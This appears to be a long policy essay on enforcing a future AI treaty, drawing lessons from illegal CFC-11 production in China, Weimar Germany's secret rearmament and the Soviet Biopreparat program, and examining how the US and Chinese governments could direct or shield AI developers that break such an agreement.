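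The treaty was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has ratified. Rich countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family that includes CFC-11, by 1995, and developing countries had until 2010. Rich countries also pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries switch to other chemicals. Manufacturers had widely used CFC-11 to form the bubbles in polyurethane foam, which insulates buildings and refrigerators. Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006.

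### How scientists found the new emissions

The US atmospheric agency, NOAA, regularly collects air samples at remote sites around the world. In 2014 one of its scientists, Stephen Montzka, noticed that the amount of CFC-11 in the samples was falling more slowly than before. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, he first wondered whether he had made a mistake in the laboratory. He compared three ways of measuring the gas, then checked his results with a second international network.

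*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that yearly emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that increase, but they could not explain all of the evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, and the paper's simulations reproduced this only when emissions increased. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia.

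Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so Montzka and colleagues considered whether it could be the source. For that to be true, the share leaking out each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought improbable. They concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it.

In 2019, a second team, led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol, traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team used measurements from stations in South Korea and on a Japanese island, which are close enough to China to detect its pollution. They then simulated the path of the polluted air using weather data, as the scientists explain in Dialogue Earth. Emissions from eastern China had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has traced the rest, partly because large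 areas of the world have no station nearby.

### How investigators found the companies

Air samples could point to a province but not to a factory. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a nonprofit that specialises in undercover work, looked for the companies responsible. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11. The investigators had approached 21 producers, according to Plastics Today's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018). Executives told them that using CFC-11 was common across the industry.

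EIA used these conversations to estimate that China emitted between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. This estimate is less reliable than the atmospheric measurements, because it depends on the executives knowing what their competitors were doing and telling the truth about it.

The Chinese authorities found much less. They checked 19 companies that EIA had named, and by August 2018 they had detected CFC-11 at only one and were still investigating six, according to a Chinese embassy letter that EIA quoted. In a national campaign that autumn, they inspected 1,172 companies and found it at ten (Fountain and Buckley 2019). According to China Daily, the ministry said it had found no large-scale use.

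The low count probably reflects when and how the inspections were done, as well as how much CFC-11 companies were using. Inspectors tested products at only 394 of the 1,172 companies, and the campaign began after the press had reported the scandal, so factories had time to change their stock. One factory had told EIA that it kept a supply of the legal alternative "just for show". In November, EIA (2018) published laboratory tests that confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated.

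### What a factory saved and what it risked

A company representative told EIA that HCFC-141b, the main legal alternative, cost about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne more than CFC-11. Several companies also said CFC-11 made better foam. Government policy had widened the price gap. The government wanted better-insulated buildings, which increased demand for foam, but it was also cutting the supply of HCFC-141b because it too harms the ozone layer, though less than CFC-11 does.

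Zhang Wenbo, the owner of a refrigerator factory in Shandong, told The New York Times, "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent" (*In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*). He said nobody had come to check what his factory used.

A company that was caught faced confiscation and a fine of between 5,000 and 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. After the 2018 campaign, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 each. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be each year to outweigh the savings. The quantities are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the value of any confiscated goods.

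| Foaming agent used per year | Saving per year | Threshold with the average 2018 fine | Threshold with the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 10,000 yuan | 4% | 1% |
| 100 tonnes | 100,000 yuan | 43% | 10% |
| 500 tonnes | 500,000 yuan | none (214%) | 50% |

The actual risk of punishment was far lower than any of these thresholds. China punished four companies for using CFC-11 between 2010 and 2018, a ministry spokesperson told reporters (Cooling Post). EIA thought up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to it (Global Insulation 2018). Even if only 1,000 did, China punished just 0.4 percent of them over the whole period. At that rate, the penalty would have had to exceed 125 million yuan to deter a company that saved 500,000 yuan over five years.

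Before 2018, Chinese authorities dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production and destroyed 84 tonnes of the gas, equal to only about four days of the extra emissions from eastern China. Producers were hard to catch because they worked in remote places, often had no registered business and moved when discovered. One plant made 1,100 tonnes in 11 months before officials closed it in 2012.

### From denial to enforcement

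China first responded publicly at a treaty meeting in Vienna in July 2018, where its delegation condemned EIA for spreading "baseless accusations" and gathering evidence illegally (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). The delegation treated the atmospheric study with more respect, but suggested that scientists should privately warn the countries concerned before publishing. A private warning might have led to faster raids, but it would also have let a government do nothing without anyone noticing.

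China's tone had changed by November, when its delegation admitted that the country's monitoring was "extremely weak" and described what it had done since the summer. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which is China's own account, lists three hidden production sites that the authorities dismantled in 2018 and 2019. One was behind a seafood workshop. Police arrested two suspects at the third site, and five from another were on bail awaiting trial. The report mentions no prison sentences.

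Controlling the raw material may have been the most useful measure. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese companies produced, as a by-product of other chemicals. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 every day and required the companies to meter their output continuously. Monitoring 16 producers is much easier than searching thousands of foam factories. Similarly, monitoring a few chip vendors is easier than searching for every data centre.

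Ten chemical companies also set up a fund that pays informants between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. The top reward is more than twice the average fine from 2018. A reward paid as a share of such a fine could never be that large, so industry funding is one way to encourage reports where fines are small.

### The fall in emissions

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (give or take 6,000), or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). That brought them to 52,000 tonnes, about their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The fall happened before the pandemic began, so the pandemic cannot explain it.

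Montzka and colleagues think that stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in emissions. They also point out that inspectors had found very little production compared with the emissions, so most of the producers must have stopped without getting caught. Publicity may have frightened them, or they may have run out of carbon tetrachloride.

Some companies may have stopped making CFC-11 before the violations became public. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China fell one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. China had tightened its controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before the first study appeared. Outside pressure therefore probably sped up a crackdown that had already started in some places.

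Enforcement came too late to stop companies from making foam that may hold between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of the illegal gas, which will leak out over the coming decades. Manufacturers may also be tempted to cheat again. China banned HCFC-141b in spray foam from July 2026, according to the compliance consultancy CIRS, so they must again pay for an unfamiliar alternative or find an illegal one.

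### Local officials who looked away

This case falls between a company defying its government and a government shielding a company. The national government had banned CFC-11 and had little reason to want it back, but some local officials appear to have protected the factories that used it.

A company representative told EIA that local officers would call him before the city's environmental bureau inspected the factory and tell him to shut it down. Avipsa Mahapatra, who leads EIA's climate campaign, said that staff at other companies had boasted of similar warnings. A manager at a legitimate chemical company told The New York Times that local governments "turn a blind eye" because there was money to be made.

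These accounts come from people in the industry, some of whom may have wanted to impress an investigator posing as a customer. They do not show how common the protection was. Not every local government protected illegal producers. Officials in Shandong said they had shut 15 illegal producers of CFC-11 and a similar chemical between 2013 and 2015.

Shandong officials knew that illegal CFC-11 production continued. A provincial environment office described "quite vigorous illegal production" in 2016, two years before Montzka's study. A Shandong official wrote the following year that few suspects had received the punishment they deserved.

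Failure to act on violations was therefore as much of a problem as failure to detect them. Suppose local officials knew about half of the factories using CFC-11 but acted against only one in 50 of those. A factory's chance of punishment would be 1 percent. If pressure from Beijing made officials act against half of the factories they knew about, the chance would rise to 25 percent without any improvement in detection. According to the table, a 25 percent chance would deter a company using 100 tonnes a year if it expected the maximum fine.

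Local governments could also undermine an AI agreement by protecting companies. A Chinese province or an American state might warn a developer about an inspection because the developer's data centres bring in tax revenue. In 2019 China's environment ministry sent its own officers to inspect factories alongside local staff. A national AI regulator could do the same without telling local officials in advance which site it would visit.

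### Why Beijing had more to gain by acting

China gained more from complying with the treaty than its companies gained from cheating. In 2013, the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million, or about $23 million a year, to stop producing HCFCs by 2030 (ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs*). Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported CFC-11 production worldwide averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. Even if Chinese foam makers had used all of it, they would have saved $4 million to $15 million a year at the reported price difference.

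That money was at some risk. At the Vienna meeting, Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFCs. In November the parties asked for a review of how to deal with illegal production, in consultation with the fund. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* said the review could lead to financial penalties or to more help with the cost of compliance.

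China also had reason to protect its good record under the treaty, and it could do so by treating the factories as criminal operations. Closing them did the country little harm because most were small and a legal industry could replace them.

### When the government wants the violation

An AI agreement would lack some of these advantages. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so South Korea and Japan could measure it without China's permission. A forbidden training run releases nothing similar that would distinguish it from a permitted one. Even though CFC-11 could be measured from abroad, the first study was published about five years after emissions began to rise, far longer than the 12-month response window in the earlier examples.

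Better monitoring could shorten the delay. Ray Weiss, one of the leaders of the second measurement network, compared the gaps in ozone monitoring with the 80 stations and roughly 300 seismographs used to detect secret nuclear tests. He said in a statement from the University of Bristol that the treaty's members have since taken steps to measure more regions. An equivalent system for AI would need data from chip makers, power companies and satellites. Governments would find its results harder to dismiss if it were independent of any country's intelligence services.

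The larger problem is that evidence leads to punishment only if the host government wants to punish the company. If a government expected a secret training run to be worth $55 billion, as the developer did in earlier examples, other countries would have to threaten it with a larger loss to give it a reason to stop the run. $55 billion is over 140 times what the Multilateral Fund offered China.

Governments have sometimes planned treaty violations themselves. Prosecuting a company involved could then expose the government's own part, as in the Matrix Churchill trial. China denounced EIA even though it had little to lose by admitting the problem. A government that had ordered the violation would have much stronger reasons to keep denying it.

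## Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union: governments that used companies to break treaties

In the 1920s the German armed forces paid private firms to develop weapons that the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Half a century later, after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union developed them inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Neither government wanted to punish the violators it was paying, and in both countries people risked more by exposing the work than by doing it.

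### What the inspectors missed at Krupp

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. The Allies also decided which factories could make arms. They allowed Krupp, Germany's main arms maker, to produce only its largest guns. Allied inspectors reached Krupp's works in Essen in May 1920. Before they left in 1926, they oversaw the destruction of about 10,000 machines and more than 800,000 tools and gauges.

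The Allies could not destroy what Krupp's engineers knew. The firm kept its skilled workers busy making padlocks, milk cans and cash registers, often at a loss, so that it could return to weapons later. In January 1922 it secretly agreed with the Defence Ministry to help develop the smaller guns that the Allies had forbidden it to make. For political reasons, the two sides chose a gentlemen's agreement over a formal contract. Other work went through front organisations and foreign partners.

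| Organisation | Location | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| I.v.S., a dummy company | Netherlands, from 1922 | Designed submarines for foreign navies, to keep German designers in practice |
| Bofors, a Swedish arms maker | Sweden, until 1935 | Built guns to Krupp's designs and let German officers watch the tests |
| "Koch and Kienzle" | Berlin, 1925–27 | Housed Krupp's gun designers under a false name |
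| Gefu, a holding company | Berlin and Moscow, from 1922 | Passed army money to German firms in Russia |

Most of what we know about Krupp's part comes from the prosecution's opening statement at a 1947 war crimes trial, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 10*. The prosecutors quoted the firm's own papers. Many of these date from the Nazi years, when Krupp wanted credit for its defiance and, in one case, higher prices from the army, so they may exaggerate the firm's foresight. A secret history by the German navy supports the account of the submarine work.

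Krupp said it had lost several hundred million marks between 1918 and 1933 by staying ready for war. It recovered the money once Hitler rearmed openly. Its net profit was 57 million marks in 1935 and 112 million in 1941, according to trial records reproduced by PHDN, a history website.

The German government got what it wanted too. Germany renounced the arms limits in March 1935 and had a new submarine in service three and a half months later. By then Britain had agreed to let Germany have submarines.

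### Junkers and the secret factory near Moscow

Junkers, an aircraft maker, fared much worse. In March 1922 it signed a secret contract with the army to build planes at Fili, near Moscow, where Allied inspectors could not go. The army promised 140 million marks, but inflation was destroying the currency, and a payment of 35 million marks that July was worth only $66,000. *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (Byers, 2002) describes how the army hid the project from the Foreign Office. The army also hid its dealings with the Russian military from President Friedrich Ebert, who had forbidden them. A state-directed violation may therefore be the work of one ministry that hides it from the others, although international law still treats an army's acts as the state's.

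The need for secrecy gave the firm some power over the army. After the army bought fighters from his rival Anthony Fokker in 1923, Hugo Junkers threatened to tell the press about Fili. The army then ordered 100 planes from him and lent the firm $500,000. The following spring the firm took its complaints to the Foreign Office, and the army agreed to provide another four million gold marks.

But the firm had no neutral body to turn to when the money ran out. Junkers asked for arbitration in October 1924, and the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt, refused on "military and political grounds". A year later the firm could not pay its staff. The Transport Ministry advanced it 655,000 marks and took 80 percent of its airline in return. Byers partly blames Junkers, who had expanded too fast and whose firm kept two sets of accounts to hide its use of Fili money in Germany.

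This quarrel helped expose the project. The Manchester Guardian reported on the army's Russian arrangements in December 1926. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a left-wing text from the period, says that a Junkers memorandum had been available for nine months and confirmed the reports. Papers Past's *Germany and Soviet* says that in 1928 a Socialist member of parliament gave a newspaper the project's code names, which included "cases" for aeroplanes. Inspectors looking for a state-directed AI project might benefit from talking to contractors who think the government owes them money.

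### What the Allies knew

The Allies heard about Fili long before the newspapers did. The website Aviation of World War II quotes a French report from 1923, at most two years after the contract, that named Junkers as the main supplier of the Soviet air force.

The Allied response was weak. In June 1925 the Allies formally accused Germany of failing to disarm, and they kept their troops in the Cologne area for about a year longer than planned. After that they wanted reconciliation. The French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 had been much harsher, but it punished Germany for missing reparations payments, not for illegal weapons. It still disrupted the weapons work more than the inspectors' complaints did, because it cut off Junkers's supply of aluminium alloy and forced Krupp to move its gun designers.

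Tscheu (2026) finds in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* that by the mid-1920s the Allied governments knew about most of Germany's illegal rearmament and partly tolerated it. German diplomats worried more about the public abroad than about these governments. In 1926 the German envoy in Brussels warned that press reports about the army were turning ordinary people against Germany, while experienced politicians took less notice.

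Publicity can therefore deter a state even when foreign intelligence services already know what is published, because voters may force their governments to act. In the deterrence formula, publicity raises the chance of a response.

### Prison for the journalists

In March 1929 Walter Kreiser wrote in the magazine Die Weltbühne that two supposedly civilian flying units, one of them part of the airline Lufthansa, belonged to the navy and the army, and that each had 30 to 40 aircraft. In November 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

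The court accepted that the units were disguised military ones, but it held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country and could seek to enforce the law only through German authorities. In a 1928 case, it had criticised two other journalists for not reporting their suspicions to the authorities first. Their lawyers replied that the Defence Ministry never responded to such reports.

Building military aircraft was also a crime, with a maximum penalty of three months in prison under a 1926 regulation. Ossietzky's daughter pointed this out when she tried to have her father's case reopened. His sentence for publishing was six times as long. A 1927 Defence Ministry memorandum had warned that officials who prepared a larger army could face trial, but there is no sign that any did.

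Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the daughter's appeal in BGH (1992). It did not rule on whether the conviction was just, because German law allows a closed case to be reopened only on narrow grounds. To reopen it, she had to prove that foreign governments already knew the exact details in the article. The writer Kurt Tucholsky had insisted in *Für Carl v. Ossietzky* that the French knew them, but the French military archive would not release its files on the matter.

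Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and left under an amnesty that December, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He won the Nobel Peace Prize and died in 1938 from the effects of his imprisonment.

Journalists were convicted of treason less often than his fame suggests. The supreme court convicted them in only eleven cases, and most of those convicted were communists. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt (2021) counts 1,071 people convicted of treason or espionage between 1924 and 1927, but Tscheu warns that totals like this mix very different offences. The Foreign Office often had cases dropped because a trial would suggest that Germany had something to hide. One of the journalists tried in 1928 had said he was not worried about being prosecuted.

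An engineer at Krupp who spoke out had more reason to worry than a journalist did. The court was harsher in treason cases that did not involve journalists, and the engineer would also have lost their job.

### Biopreparat's cover

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing or producing biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, shortly after Soviet leaders had decided to build up a large new biological weapons program based on genetic engineering. The convention took effect in March 1975. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet program became the largest of its kind that any country has ever run.

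The military ran its own laboratories, and Biopreparat did much of the research. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, describes it as a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation, with several thousand scientists and technicians. A real company might have weighed the profit against the risk of punishment, but Biopreparat was an arm of the state, which set its tasks and funded it.

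Scientists had their own reasons to take part. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and its most influential advocate, Yuri Ovchinnikov, wanted money to catch up. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists, and most of them agreed that Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support for the program.

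The KGB also gave staff a moral reason to continue. At compulsory briefings, it told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Some scientists found the briefings crude, but others may have believed them. Bowles thought most people would obey a rule as long as cheats got caught, and the KGB was telling staff that the other side was cheating and going unpunished.

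### Pasechnik and Alibek

Western governments had suspected a violation for years. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the United States asked whether a weapons laboratory had caused the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The Convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. A country could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

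Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* reports that Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to open the facilities to inspectors. British and American experts visited several of them in January 1991.

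A return visit led to the next defection. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, was deputy director of Biopreparat, according to a University of Maryland (2019) presentation. By his own account, he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and realised that the United States had no such program. He defected in 1992. Letting a rival's scientists visit can therefore reassure their government and also show the scientists that their own leaders have lied.

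President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the program to stop. Russia faced few consequences. Western governments do not appear to have imposed sanctions over the violation, and they later paid some of the former weapons scientists to do civilian research. More than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left after 1991, but the Soviet Union's collapse explains that better than any punishment does. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again said the program had been purely defensive. Zilinskas notes that Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders.

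The Convention still has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance because it feared that verification would expose companies' confidential information.

### Which corporate deterrents survived?

| Deterrent | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Reversed: courts jailed people who exposed violations | Reversed: defecting was treason |
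| Fines | Reversed: the state paid the firms | Disappeared: the state would have been fining itself |
| Loss of licence | Survived while Allied inspectors were present | Disappeared |
| Insider reports | Survived, at the risk of prison | Survived only through defection |

The threat to close Krupp's works lasted longest because it came from foreign governments. The firm dismissed a senior official who had swapped the number on a gun barrel to save it from the inspectors. Krupp complained in its own history that the inspectors made even the slightest deviation impossible. The complaint was exaggerated, since the same history describes several deviations, but it suggests that foreign inspectors with the power to close a factory can restrain a company whose government wants it to cheat.

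Once the inspectors had gone, the army could keep a firm working because the firm depended on it. During the 1922 contract talks, the army had threatened to replace Junkers with Fokker. A frontier developer that relied on government contracts might likewise lose them if it refused to take part in a secret training run.

Foreign prosecutors could act only after Germany's total defeat. In 1947, American prosecutors charged Krupp's managers with planning aggressive war and cited the firm's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles as evidence. The judges dismissed that charge but convicted most of the managers of other crimes, mainly the use of forced labour.

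An employee who reports a rogue company can go to the police and may receive protection or a reward, but when the state directs the violation, the police work for the violator. An insider must then usually leave the country to report it safely, so asylum matters more than a reward. Soviet law treated refusing to return from abroad as treason, with a maximum penalty of death. A government can also prevent most reports by controlling who travels.

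### Are state programs too big to hide?

A state program usually needs more people, buildings and money than a company's secret project, so it should be easier to find. The German case partly supports this. French officials knew about Fili within two years, and the public learned of it within five. But rearmament continued, and Germany announced it in 1935, 13 years after Krupp's secret agreement. Better detection would have made little difference unless the Allies had been more willing to act.

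The Soviet case is harder to reconcile with the argument. If Biopreparat had 5,000 employees and each had a 0.2 percent chance of reporting the program in a given year, like the company employees in the earlier example, a report in the first year would have been almost certain. But the first major defector appeared more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. One such report in 14 years implies a chance of only about 7 percent in any 12-month response window, far below the 32 percent needed to deter a state in Gan's example. A single case gives only a rough estimate, and intelligence services may have had sources they never disclosed. Still, fear, travel controls and propaganda seem to have offset the greater chance of a report that comes with having more employees.

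Size helps with AI mainly because large data centres are hard to conceal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the companies that own them. It predicts that many of the others can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Like Scher and colleagues, it suggests that 100,000 H100s in one place would be hard to hide, though it does not rule out hiding them. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about seven hours.

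*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs, because only its chips and data centres take up much space and research needs relatively few chips. It recommends sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project, and secure channels for whistleblowers. A foreign government could run a sting on a company's suppliers fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble reaching scientists whose own government watched them as closely as the KGB watched scientists at Biopreparat.

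## AI development directed by governments

Most of the leading AI developers in the United States and China are private companies that compete with one another and sell to the public. Neither government runs its developers the way the Soviet Union ran Biopreparat, but both have ways to influence them, and either could turn a company's training run into a state project fairly quickly. A company that broke an AI agreement on its government's orders would have little to fear from the courts at home.

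### American contracts, reviews and the SI Force

The US government buys from the country's AI companies. Its intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court, Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI that summer. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets the company support classified projects.

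Under the test for state responsibility described earlier, none of this would make a developer's secret training run an act of the United States.

The White House has mostly relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

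Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies. Its four leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research; and the heads of the trade commission and the federal personnel office. The force brings intelligence and defence officials into regular contact with AI companies, but its announced mandate does not include ordering those companies to train models.

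The government also seems to have more say over new models than its published rules suggest. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary cyber reviews explicitly rules out treating them as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026). But VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the role of the National Security Agency (NSA) to "a secret regulatory regime".

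### What Anthropic risked by refusing

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

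After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August the California court held these measures unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views.

Anthropic lost a second case in September. An appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law, so the department can still keep Claude out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

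Although the dispute concerned how the military could use a model rather than whether a company had to train one, it is the best recent evidence of what an American developer risks by refusing its government. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But it could refuse in public, sue and stay in business, which no institute director at Biopreparat could have done. A company that earned most of its money from defence might have given in. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A government that wanted a forbidden training run could likewise ask several developers until one agreed.

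### The pause in cryptography research

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government in 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, says that all three paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

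No law appears to have required the pause. The NSA is now considering firmer rules, under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make such decisions.

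This is stronger evidence of state direction than the defence contracts. The government privately changed what leading developers were researching, without a formal order that anyone could challenge in court.

### Investment, party oversight and travel limits in China

The Chinese state invests in AI companies directly. In January 2025 it set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and several city governments have bought stakes in Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. Even a small stake can bring influence. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

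Chinese law also gives the Communist Party and the security services access to private companies. Companies must support the work of party branches among their staff. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. Developers must pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

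Outsiders can rarely see how often officials use these powers to decide what a company trains. Officials also do not always get what they want. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading developer, to train a model on Huawei's chips, but that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for the training after repeated technical failures.

Travel limits matter more for detection. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. These limits may have been meant to protect trade secrets, but they would also make it harder for an engineer to defect, as Pasechnik did in Paris.

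### Legal protection for companies that follow orders

American law offers several ways to protect a company that carries out a forbidden training run for the government.

| Legal means | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act immunity | Damages and penalties for obeying an order under the Act | Acts the order did not require; foreign courts |
| Government-contractor defence | Injury claims over designs the government approved | Criminal charges |
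| State secrets privilege | Civil suits that depend on secret evidence | Criminal charges |
| Classification | Reports to the press, the public or foreign inspectors | Reports to inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress |
| Decision not to prosecute | Federal charges for now | State law, private suits and prosecution by a later administration |

Immunity under the Defense Production Act is probably the strongest of these, because it holds even if a court later finds the government's order invalid. But it applies only to orders, so a company that had agreed to an informal request could not rely on it. It also doesn't oblige the government to cover a company's costs. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, could not make the government repay what they had spent settling veterans' claims. Lawyers disagree about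 whether the Act could force a developer to build a new model instead of supplying an existing one.

The government-contractor defence comes from a 1988 case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open an escape hatch. The Supreme Court said the manufacturer would not be liable if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the helicopter met them, and the manufacturer had warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. For AI, this defence would matter only after a model had hurt someone.

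The state secrets privilege can end a lawsuit against a private company even if the company did what the plaintiffs say. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed a suit by five men who said that a Boeing subsidiary had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured, because the court thought that hearing the case would risk exposing secrets. In a criminal case, the government may instead have to choose between revealing evidence and dropping the charge.

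Classification would be the biggest obstacle to discovering violations. American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, but an engineer who thought they had done so would risk prison by sending the details to an international inspectorate. The NSA's proposed clearances could extend this problem to research that began as ordinary company work. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own findings.

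Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, and a president can pardon federal crimes. Congress can also grant immunity afterwards, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped the government carry out surveillance without warrants, which ended dozens of lawsuits. A law implementing an AI agreement could say that no government order excuses a forbidden training run, but a later Congress could repeal that provision.

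China needs fewer special doctrines because its courts and prosecutors answer to the Communist Party. Since 2018, prosecutors have been able to drop a case involving major national interests if the suspect confesses and the country's top prosecution office approves. Companies may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. People with access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and passing secrets to foreigners can be punished by life in prison or, in the most serious cases, death.

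### The same training run under government orders

The $500 billion developer from the earlier example stands to gain $5 billion from a secret training run. If it acts on its own and someone discovers the run, it forfeits the gain, pays a $50 billion fine at home, and loses $20 billion in customers, staff and investment. It also faces a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion in business abroad, an expected loss of $10 billion. The table shows the effect of removing the domestic penalties one at a time.

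| Situation | Gain | Loss if discovered | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company acts alone | $5 billion | $80 billion | 6% |
| The government waives the fine | $5 billion | $30 billion | 14% |
| Customers, staff and investors also accept the run as patriotic | $5 billion | $10 billion | 33% |
| The government also lets the company keep the gain | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| The government would also take away $6 billion in contracts if the company refused | $11 billion | $10 billion | none (110%) |

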